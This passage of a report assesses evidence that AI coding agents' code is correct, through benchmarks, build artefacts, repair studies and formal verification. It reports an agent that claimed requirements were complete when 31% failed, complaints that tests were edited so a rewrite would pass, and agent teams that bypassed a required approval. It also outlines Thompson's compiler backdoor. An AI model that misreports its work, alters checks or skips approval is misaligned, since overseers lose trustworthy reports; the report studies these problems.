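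The maintainers refused about 60% of the agents' passing patches, but not always because the patches were wrong. The audits that strengthened the tests give a better estimate of how many were wrong, at 11% to 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers can also be mistaken about whether a patch works, since they had to judge largely by reading the code.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. METR's baseline gives this view some support, because the human reviewers rejected a third of previously merged patches and so were not very consistent. But the paper's first evidence is the rise in SWE-bench scores, which overstated how many patches METR's maintainers would accept. Agents would also have to be good at reviewing, and those in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment did barely better than chance.

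### Whether the tests are too strict

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). The audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu suggest that overly strict tests are much more common than this.

Differences between the samples explain most of the conflict. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that its o3 model had trouble solving, and tasks whose tests reject correct fixes are very likely to be among them. OpenAI found such tests in about 75 tasks, which is 15% of the whole benchmark.

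The share of failing patches that are actually right also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose that the tests for 15% of tasks reject every sound fix, and that the other tests make no mistakes:

| | Agent that truly solves 50% of tasks | Agent that truly solves 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| Right but rejected | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| Wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Share of failing patches that are right | 13% | 57% |

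METR's agents were closer to the weaker one, so most of their failures were probably real. Aggarwal and Hu studied the top leaderboard entries, which have fewer ordinary failures left.

METR also applied a stricter standard, because a maintainer had to be willing to merge the patch. If maintainers accept 40% to 70% of correct patches, they would accept 5% to 9% of the weaker agent's failing ones, which is close to the one issue in 27. A sample of 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not choose those patches at random. Its result therefore gives little reason to doubt the audits. Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 that 5% to 10% of tasks in Verified were faulty, which now looks too low.

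### Turning review comments into tests

A pull request usually changes during a long exchange between contributor and maintainers, and OpenAI blames this for some of the mismatch between issues, merged code and tests. The exchange also contains requirements that the issue never mentioned. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned some of these requirements into tests in *SWE-Gate*.

One example comes from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted Pydantic to leave out certain extra fields when it writes out an object. The first version did this, but it also changed a public data format that other people's programs might depend on. A reviewer objected and suggested adding a new parameter instead, which the contributor did. The first version would pass a functional test that checks whether the fields are gone, but fail a compatibility test that checks whether the old format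 still works.

He and colleagues used language models to collect comments like this from merged pull requests. They discarded requests they couldn't test, such as those about naming, formatting or documentation. An AI agent then moved each requirement to a suitable place in another project and planted a bug there. Every task had to include two sample repairs that fixed the bug, only one of which also met the extra requirement. This showed that a repair could fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that it was possible to do both. After a person inspected each surviving task, 303 tasks from 75 projects remained.

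In one task, a program that exports tables to the file format of Stata, a statistics package, silently accepts a data type it can't handle. The functional test checks that the repaired program raises an error. The extra requirement, which He and colleagues call a review constraint, is that the error message must name the unsupported type.

Four models attempted every task twice, once with the constraint written out in their instructions and once without it:

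| Model | Passed the functional tests (constraint stated) | Share of those that met the constraint | Same share when the constraint was not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 of 303 | 70.5% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 of 303 | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 of 303 | 64.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 of 303 | 46.4% | 20.8% |

When the instructions left out the constraint, about half the repairs that passed the functional tests broke it. Those repairs are hard to call incorrect, because the agents had to guess what a reviewer would want. When the instructions stated the constraint, 221 of the 644 passing repairs (34%) still broke it, and those repairs were incorrect because the constraint was part of the specification.

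GPT-5.5 met 82% of the constraints about telling a missing value from an empty one, but only 63% of those that required the repair to cover cases related to the reported one. An agent that focuses on the reported failure can easily miss these related cases.

Some models did worse on the functional tests when the constraint was stated. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 71.6% to 61.7%, perhaps because the extra requirement made the repair harder. Some of that drop may be chance, since each task was attempted only once in each condition.

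The 34% doesn't estimate the rate in everyday pull requests. He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could break the constraint, which raises the figure. But they also left out all reviewer requests that a program can't check, and tests help least with those.

### Whole assignments in a simulated company

The instructions in SWE-Gate state everything that the tests check, but employees often have to find out what the job requires. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether agents can do this, using 101 development assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a short handover note and joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues. It has to get the remaining requirements from them and from workplace records, some of which conflict, and then write the code. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent has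 eight hours and that the reference solution averages nearly 3,000 new lines of code across 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all of its hidden tests pass.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour and completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference between 63% and 8%. If an assignment had ten independent requirements and the agent met each with probability 0.63, it would meet all ten only 1% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.79 would raise that to 9%. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, its share of passing tests rose to about 79%, but it still completed only eight assignments. Evidently the requirements are not independent, and finding them was not the only obstacle.

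Overly strict tests might also explain some low completion rates. If a single test requires a detail that nobody stated, even good work will fail the whole assignment, so such faults distort an all-or-nothing score more than an average. Unless someone has audited the tests, a low completion rate is therefore weaker evidence of bad work than it seems.

Xuan followed Claude Opus 5.5 through its assignments to see where requirements got lost. The agent's first question on a topic went to the right colleague 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait, and Cornelißen reports that it never asked again in 153 of 450 such cases. Of the failed tests that Xuan could trace to a particular requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent did know about.

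At the end, Opus 5.5 wrote a note listing what it had done. It reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests, and a manager who relied on the note could not have told which ones. The study's use of other language models limits these figures. GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and real people might have answered differently. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour.

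*sudo L7* (2026) tests whether agents can do the work of a staff engineer, a senior developer with broad responsibilities, and it grades honest reporting directly. More than half of the criteria an attempt must meet are about something other than whether the code works. An attempt with working code can fail because the agent did not point out a risk or because it overstated one claim. The strongest agents pass only about half their attempts.

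Approval from other agents is not a safe substitute for tests. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) adapts 250 SWE-bench issues for teams of four or five agents, each with some private information and part of the authority to approve the change. Teams completed the required review and approval steps far more often than their patches passed the official tests, which are scored separately. When an agent responsible for approval could not verify a change, some teams waited until they ran out of turns, and others went ahead without its approval.

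Some models complete more than half of the assignments on another such benchmark. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 workdays of general office work and uses programs to check business outcomes, deadlines and forbidden actions. A day counts as completed only if the agent fulfils every duty and does nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than either of the leading models in SWE-CoWork, completed 69.6% of the days, and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Office duties are too different from 3,000-line programming assignments for a direct comparison, but the wide gap between models suggests that SWE-CoWork's low completion rates could soon be out of date.

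## What build artefacts and deployed code show

SWE-CoWork and ORGWorld had tests or checking programs ready before any agent started work. Someone who downloads a program that agents wrote, or whose company runs one, usually has only whatever the build left behind and, later, some record of how the program behaved in use.

### What each artefact establishes

Suppose a shop's software adds a discount to the price instead of subtracting it. Every artefact in this table could still look normal.

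| Artefact | What it establishes | How the mistake survives |
|---|---|---|
| Successful compile | The code follows the language's grammar and, in many languages, its types of data match | Adding two numbers is as legal as subtracting them |
| Running demonstration | The program copes with the inputs shown | The presenter buys something with no discount |
| Log | The program reached the lines that write the log entries | "Discount applied" appears whichever way the sum went |
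| Coverage report | The tests executed certain lines | No test compared the total with the right one |
| Screenshot | The screen looked like this at one moment | The total is a believable price |
| Signed provenance record | A particular build system made this file from a particular version of the source code | That version already had the mistake |

A signed provenance statement says where a file came from, and its cryptographic signature lets anyone check that the file hasn't been altered. This protects users against a tampered download, but not against faults in the original program.

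Artefacts are more useful for showing that software is wrong than for showing that it is correct. If the compiler rejects the code, that version cannot run, and if a coverage report lists a line as unexecuted, no test in that run checked it. A screenshot or log can also become a test if someone supplies a correct version to compare it with, such as a reference image.

A successful compile rules out more errors in some languages than in others. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors that a C compiler accepts, which is one reason all three large agent-built programs described below use Rust or moved to it.

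### A backdoor that leaves no trace in the source

People review source code, but computers run the compiled program, and the two can differ. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how someone could exploit this. The target is the login command of the Unix operating system, and the trick relies on the C compiler being itself a C program, so that each version of the compiler compiles the next:

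1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the login command and compiles it so that it also accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
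4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

From then on, clean source produces a compiler with the backdoor, and that compiler puts the backdoor into the login command. No review of either program's source can find it. A provenance record wouldn't help either, since it would correctly show clean source and the official compiler. Tests run the compiled program, so they could catch the backdoor, but only if a tester happened to try the secret password.

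An ordinary bug in a compiler opens the same gap without anyone intending it.

### A C compiler checked against GCC

In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of the human effort went into the tests and the feedback the agents received, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the check is poor.

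A compiler is a good subject for such an experiment because many ways to check its output already exist. Carlini used published compiler test suites, then existing programs such as the databases SQLite and Redis, and finally GCC, an established C compiler.

Testing the new compiler on Linux required GCC, because when a newly compiled kernel doesn't work, the failure doesn't show which of its many files was miscompiled. All 16 agents kept finding and fixing the same bug. So Carlini wrote a test that compiled a random majority of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. A further search was needed for faults that appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair.

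The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites and could build a working Linux for three families of processor. Running Linux is a far stronger demonstration than most, because a great deal of compiled code has to work together before Linux will start. But it tests only the code that runs during start-up and during whatever the user does next.

The new compiler also relied on GCC for some of the work. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit within 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Carlini says the compiler cannot yet replace an ordinary one, and that new features often broke old ones. He warns that when agents work alone, it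 is "easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

### A browser that did not build

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, published much less evidence for the web browser it announced on 14 January 2026. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents had worked for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. The post linked to the source code and showed a video of screenshots, but it gave no build instructions or test results and didn't identify a working version.

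Two days later, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to compile the code. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* reports 34 errors, failing automated checks, and no version that compiled cleanly among the latest 100 commits (saved sets of changes). The blogger concluded that the browser had apparently never built successfully.

By 19 January Cursor had added instructions. The software developer Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, described in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and Willison's own blog were readable and mostly correct, although a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button.

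Both outsiders may have been right about what they saw. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor had deliberately let agents commit code with small errors, because requiring every commit to be correct slowed the whole system badly. Lin suggested a separate "green" branch, where an agent tidies up a snapshot before release. The agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits could cover as little as six minutes. The failed builds therefore showed that the published code didn't work that day, but not that it had never worked. Even so, Cursor was responsible for naming a version that built, and could have done so in one line of the post.

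The screenshots also left open how much of the browser the agents had finished and how much they had written themselves. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the project's engineer, Willison (2026) reports that JavaScript was switched off because the agents had not finished that part. Willison also reports that the agents had used an existing library, Taffy, for some of the page layout, although the goal was a browser built from scratch. A screenshot of a news site would look much the same whoever had written the layout code.

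The agents also had weaker oracles than Carlini's. They had the official web standards, the Rust compiler, and screenshots to compare with a reference image. The standards are detailed but can't be run to test a program, and the compiler and screenshots catch only some kinds of fault.

The number of lines of code is also weak evidence. embedding-shapes later built a simpler browser in three days with a single agent and 20,000 lines of code. Willison (2026) found the result really impressive in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*.

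### Bun and its old tests

A stronger case followed in the summer with the translation of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's creator now works there and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation. About 64 copies of Claude wrote over a million lines in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

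The oracle was Bun's existing test suite. Five days before the Bun team merged the Rust version into its main repository, Sumner announced that 99.8% of those tests passed on one version of Linux (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*). The tests predated the translation, so the agents couldn't have written them to suit the new code.

That advantage disappears wherever someone edits the tests. heise's *AI Porting* reports complaints that some old tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Such a change can be legitimate if, for example, a test relied on a quirk of the Zig version, but it can also remove a check that the new program fails. The pass rate is the same either way, so someone has to read each edited test. Critics also objected that Claude had overused "unsafe", a Rust keyword that lifts some of the compiler's restrictions on handling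 memory. A successful compile proves less about memory errors when more of the code is marked this way.

From 17 June, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, ran on the Rust version of Bun, and Sumner wrote that apart from a faster start on Linux "barely anyone noticed". To check whether this version had shipped, Willison (2026) searched the installed program for readable text and found "Bun v1.4.0" at a time when the newest official release was 1.3.14. This is good evidence of what Anthropic shipped, though weaker than a signed record because a developer can write any version number into a program, and it doesn't show whether Bun works correctly.

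Weeks of apparently trouble-free use in Claude Code are some evidence that Bun's code is correct, and neither the C compiler nor the browser had a comparable period of use. But this use tests only the parts of Bun that Claude Code calls, and the report that users noticed no problems comes from an employee of the company that owns both products.

### Fixes and reverts after merging

Public repositories record every later change, so researchers can follow agents' merged code and count how often somebody had to repair it. Case reports can't show how often agents' code goes wrong.

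Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, examined pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects, looking for a bug fix within 30 days that touched one of the same files. People judged a sample of these pairs, and an AI model judged the rest, to determine whether the fix repaired the agent's specific change. Of 4,505 merged pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% a confirmed one. Over a shared period, the confirmed rate was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people.

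These rates are far below the 11% to 20% of passing SWE-bench patches that auditors judged wrong. This may be partly because projects had already chosen to merge this code. The method also counts a fault only if somebody repaired it within a month, in a separate pull request and in the same file, so the true share of faulty merges is probably higher for both agents and people.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories for about a year and classified each later change by its purpose. The table gives results from both studies. A value of 1 means no difference between agents and people.

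| Measure | Study | Agents relative to people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a confirmed fix within 30 days, same repositories | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 1.62 | 1.10 to 2.39 |
| Rate at which lines change for any reason | Xia and Miller | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Rate at which bug fixes change lines | Xia and Miller | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Rate at which reverts remove lines | Xia and Miller | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |
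| Serious security warnings per line of source code changed | Xia and Miller | 1.51 | 1.33 to 1.70 |

Agents' lines of code changed about as often as people's, but more of the changes were bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Reverts, in which a project undoes a change completely, were too rare to compare reliably, and the interval for agents runs from about half the human rate to more than three times it. The security warnings come from an automatic scanner, which raises some false alarms. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' code tended to need more maintenance relative to people's.

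*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows how fragile such comparisons are by analysing the same 854,139 lines in 88 defensible ways. For agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, agents' lines tended to last longer than people's, and the choice of method changed the size of the result but hardly ever its direction. For Devin, which works on its own, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed Devin's code changing sooner. When it allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 did, which is no more than random labels would produce.

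The second approach is better because when a developer reorganises a folder and rewrites 5,000 lines in an afternoon, that is closer to one event than to 5,000.

Rahman and colleagues also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and likewise found no significant difference in the overall rate of change. But whether agents' code needed more repairs depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments, while AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and an AI model for unclear cases. One of them checked a sample of 100 changes and found close agreement.

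Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method that included human checks on individual fixes, so agents' merged code probably did need somewhat more repair. However, the pull requests they studied date from late 2024 to July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

How long code lasts is poor evidence that it is correct. A line may stay unchanged because it is right, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it.

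### What the counts leave out

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. Developers choose what to give an agent, and if they hand over the simpler jobs, agents' code will look better than it would on tasks of equal difficulty. Comparing code within the same repository removes differences between projects but not between tasks. Some of the "human" code also came from people using AI without saying so, which would tend to hide any real difference between the two.

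Counts of fixes and reverts also depend on people noticing faults, and AI may be changing how closely they look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The share reviewed by a person had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented had fallen from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the company reverted a slightly smaller share of changes, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow an AI-written change.

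This could mean that quality held up with less human review, perhaps because automated reviewers now covered 84% of the changes, or that fewer people were there to spot mistakes. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss undiscovered defects, maintenance problems and incidents such as outages.

The studies of public repositories don't count incidents either. A fair comparison would need incident reports that record whether an agent wrote the faulty code, and data on how much code agents and people each contributed. Surveys are a weak substitute. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes carried out for Undo. Undo sells AI tools for finding the causes of software failures, so it benefits if customers believe these failures are increasing.

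Real use has a clear advantage over a test suite because the inputs come from actual users. That makes the 3/*n* rule for failure-free runs more appropriate, but only after adjusting for unreported failures. If a program fails on a share θ of its uses and people report a share *r* of the failures, a reported failure occurs on a share θ*r* of uses. After *n* uses without a report, the 95% upper limit on θ is about 3/(*nr*).

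With 300,000 uses and every failure reported, the limit is one failure in 100,000 uses. If people report only one failure in a hundred, the limit rises to one in 1,000. Automatic crash reports can bring *r* close to 1 for crashes, but they don't detect the error in the shop that adds its discounts, because the program doesn't crash and a customer has to check the bill to notice.

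## Proof in place of tests

Formal verification could have caught the shop's mistake before the first sale. It means producing a proof that a program meets its specification and having a machine check the proof. If the specification had said that the total must equal the price minus the discount, nobody could have proved that a program that adds the discount met it. Formal verification doesn't require anyone to choose test cases or wait for complaints, but someone still has to write the specification.

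### How a verifier works

Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list. The precondition, which states what the caller must supply, is that the list contains at least one number. The postcondition, which states what the program must deliver, is that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it. The program stores the first number as the largest so far, then goes through the rest and replaces the stored number whenever it finds a larger one.

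A verifier can't try every list. Instead it uses a loop invariant, a fact that stays true all the way through the loop. Here the invariant is that the best so far is one of the numbers already seen, and none of those is larger. The verifier has to prove three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start. The program has seen one number, and that number is the best so far.
2. Each step preserves it. If the next number is larger than the best, it becomes the best, and it is also larger than everything before it. If not, the old best is still at least as large as everything seen.
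3. At the end it gives the postcondition. The program has now seen the whole list, so the best is in the list and nothing in the list is larger.

The verifier must also prove that the loop ends and that there is a first number to read. The second of these follows from the precondition. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an automatic solver looks for these proofs. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

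The proof is worth little if the postcondition is too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a postcondition that requires only a result of at least 0. A program that ignores the list and returns 0 meets it, and the verifier is right to accept that program. Leaving out either half of the full postcondition also lets a wrong program through:

| Postcondition | A program that verifies | Its result for 5, 3, 7 |
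|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Return 0 | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number | Return the largest number plus 1 | 8 |
| The result is in the list | Return the first number | 5 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number | Return the largest number | 7 |

The postcondition in the top row is also too strong. If every number in the list is negative, the right answer is below 0, so a correct program would fail to verify. Specifications, like tests, can therefore lead a checker to accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones.

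### Programs verified against very little

Vempaty and colleagues measured how much verifiers prove when a model writes everything. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve three sets of short Python problems by writing each program in Dafny first, using prompts from an earlier project. They then checked whether the programs the verifier accepted had postconditions, and whether any of those postconditions referred to a condition defined in a separate specification.

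| Problem set | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to a named specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the last column, because a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A meaningful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice *x*", can fail their check, while a named condition that is always true would pass.

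The middle column, which is harder to dismiss, shows that about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier had therefore proved that these programs were well formed and would finish, but nothing general about their results. The prompts are a likely cause, because their example has no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks when the program runs.

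Most of these programs worked. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the original tests and 77.4% passed the stricter HumanEval+ tests. But that evidence came from the tests, and the verifier's 99.1% added little to it.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component without a link to a named specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. The failures may have come from poor specifications or from faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the program that ran the tests, or the tests themselves. The researchers could not separate these causes.

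A verified program that passes the tests may still have a poor specification. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a set of checks on the specification, including whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs don't establish it.

### Proofs for 500 real issues

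Those problems were short and self-contained. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications and proofs for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, where each issue is described in ordinary language and the fix has to work inside a large project.

In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and touches a point on each of its four sides. This extends the list example to the largest and smallest values on each axis.

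Verifying every function that a fix calls, directly or indirectly, would take far too much work, so Ma and colleagues model only the new or changed code. They use an axiom, a statement assumed without proof, to describe each unchanged function that this code calls. For the matplotlib fix, the axiom is that a certain function returns every point, in order, when set to keep them all.

Language models wrote the specifications, axioms and proofs, so the construction process includes many attempts to break them:

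1. An agent reads the issue, the human patch, the old code and the hidden tests. It writes a specification and translates the fixed and the buggy code into a language that the verifier can handle.
2. For each axiom, a program runs the real function on random inputs and on cases that an agent has chosen. If any result contradicts the axiom, or if the axiom is too weak to complete the proof, an agent revises it.
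3. The verifier must accept the fixed code and reject the buggy code. It must also reject most copies of the fix in which a single operator differs.
4. AI auditors attack the specification from both sides. A wrong program that verifies shows that the specification is too weak. An input on which the project's repaired code violates the specification shows that it is too strong.
5. Another program compares the translated fix with the real one on at least 100,000 inputs.

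Ma and colleagues state that this is not a proof about the real project. The result depends on whether the axioms are true and whether the translated code matches the Python code, and the evidence for both comes from testing and AI auditors. They used three verifiers: Nagini (which checks Python), Velvet (which is built on Lean) and Lean itself. With Velvet and Lean, the comparison in the last step runs a Python copy that an agent wrote, and they consider this the weakest part of the method.

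Preconditions and postconditions can't describe some changes, so a verifier that relies on them can't check those changes, even though a maintainer may care about them. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, it worked for 242. In 22 of the other 24, the human patch made changes of this kind, such as renaming or moving code.

### What a correct specification adds

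Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 issues to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents used formal specifications and a verifier, while others used EARS, a structured form of plain English that no verifier can check. Ranges in the table span the results for the three verifiers.

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and an audit |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | 58.2% |
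| A verifier, with instructions to write its own formal specification | 83.8% to 85.6% | – |
| Instructions to write its own plain-English specification | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% | – |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% | – |
| A correct plain-English specification | 97.8% | 80.0% |

In the audit, an AI model tries to write a test that the human patch passes and the agent's patch fails. Of the unaided agent's 425 passing patches, 134 (about 32%) failed the audit, which lowered its pass rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper reports these failures as 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points.

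That figure overestimates how many patches were wrong, because a patch can differ from the human one and still be correct. With PatchDiff, Wang and colleagues found differences in a similar share of passing patches but estimated that only 11% were wrong. The audit also works by adding tests, so it is evidence of gaps in the hidden tests that better tests could fill as well as proofs could.

The agent did much better with a correct formal specification, passing the hidden tests on an average of 95.1% of the issues. Some of that gain came from learning where to make the change, which was worth 3.2 points alone. Some may also have come from details that were in the specification but not in the issue. Ma and colleagues designed each specification so that a program that meets it will also pass the hidden tests. If a test requires something that isn't in the issue, like the "0-0-0" in Django's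 date picker, the specification has to require it too, and the agent no longer has to guess. They screened the specifications for hints about how to write the fix, but they couldn't remove an output that the tests require.

A "correct" specification in this study is therefore one that agrees with the human patch and the tests. If the tests are too strict, the specification will be too strict in the same places.

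Ma and colleagues also conclude that a specification must be formal to close the gap the audit found. With a supplied formal specification, requiring programs to verify as well as pass the tests lowered the average score by only 0.9 points. With a plain-English specification, the audit lowered it by 17.8 points. They regard verification as the stronger check because a proof rules out every violation, while an audit only searches for violations.

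But a program that satisfies its specification can still differ from the human patch wherever the specification leaves a choice, and the audit would count that difference against it. The table has no audit results for the formal specifications, so it can't show which kind of specification worked better. It does show that a correct plain-English specification raised the audited score from 58.2% to 80.0%. Much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the requirements, whatever language they are written in. A formal specification has the further advantage that a machine can check the finished program against it.

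### Why agents' own specifications fall short

Agents that wrote their own specifications did no better than agents that wrote none. Requiring the code to be verified against the agent's own formal specification changed the score by at most 1.6 points, so the agents could usually prove that their code did what they had specified. An agent that has misread the issue can make the same mistake in its specification and its code, as happens with tests and code.

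A small exception occurred when agents also knew where to make the change. Those that wrote and verified a specification scored between 89.6% and 92.0%, compared with 88.2% for those that did not. Chance may explain some of this small difference.

Ma and colleagues assessed the specifications themselves by giving the model only an issue and the project, then having three AI auditors examine what it wrote. About 56% passed: 46.0% with Nagini, 60.0% with Velvet and 61.4% with Lean. The table averages the faults over the three verifiers, and one specification can have more than one fault.

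| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| It leaves part of the task unspecified | 42.5% |
| It rules out correct behaviour | 13.1% |
| It lets a buggy version of a specified function verify | 3.9% |
| It excludes inputs that the program should handle | 3.1% |
| It assumes something untrue about unchanged code | 1.9% |

Ma and colleagues call a specification faithful if it covers everything the issue requires. Suppose the shop shows a discount on its website and on an emailed invoice. An agent could specify the web page correctly but leave out the invoice. Everything it specified and proved would be correct, but the invoice could still be wrong. Omissions like this were far more common than mistakes like the one in the "return 0" example, where the specification covers the right function but requires too little of it.

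When agents wrote both a specification and a patch, auditors rejected 92.3% of the specifications whose patches failed the hidden tests and 50.5% of those whose patches passed. Better specifications may lead to better patches, or hard issues may make both go wrong. Either way, about half of the successful patches came with a rejected specification, and calling those patches "verified" would overstate what the proof shows.

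These figures depend on the judgement of language models, which Cuadron and Gupta found to be poor code reviewers. The auditors here had more evidence, since they could test whether the verifier accepted a wrong program. The results also come from a single model.

As a possible remedy, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) propose in *Re:Form* to translate the request and the finished code into formal specifications independently, then prove that the two are equivalent. A mismatch would reveal an error, but agreement would be weaker evidence because both translations could contain the same misunderstanding. Weyuker's pseudo-oracles have the same limitation.

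### Where verified software has failed

Researchers have looked for bugs in verified software, and most of those they found were in the assumptions behind the proofs, as Fetzer and Smith had warned in the 1980s.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that the compiled program behaves as the source code does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it and ten others by generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in total. They found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number.

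"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimiser, but found some in the optimiser of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the tests could no longer find any program that CompCert's development version compiled incorrectly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. They found 16:

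| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that handles the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With an incompatible library, the tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications and test cases | 2 | The specification allowed a request to take effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

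Protocols for keeping copies in sync are hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of established systems that had not been proved correct. Verification had worked where the developers applied it. The code at the edges of the verified part was only a few hundred lines long, and ordinary testing would have been a sensible way to check it. The testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

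According to a presentation by Lean (2026), an AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean. The converted version passed the library's test suite, and the model proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, provided that the output limit is large enough. The theorem, which takes only a few lines, would also hold for a pair of functions that copied their input without compressing it, so other checks have to establish that the files get smaller and that other programs can read them.

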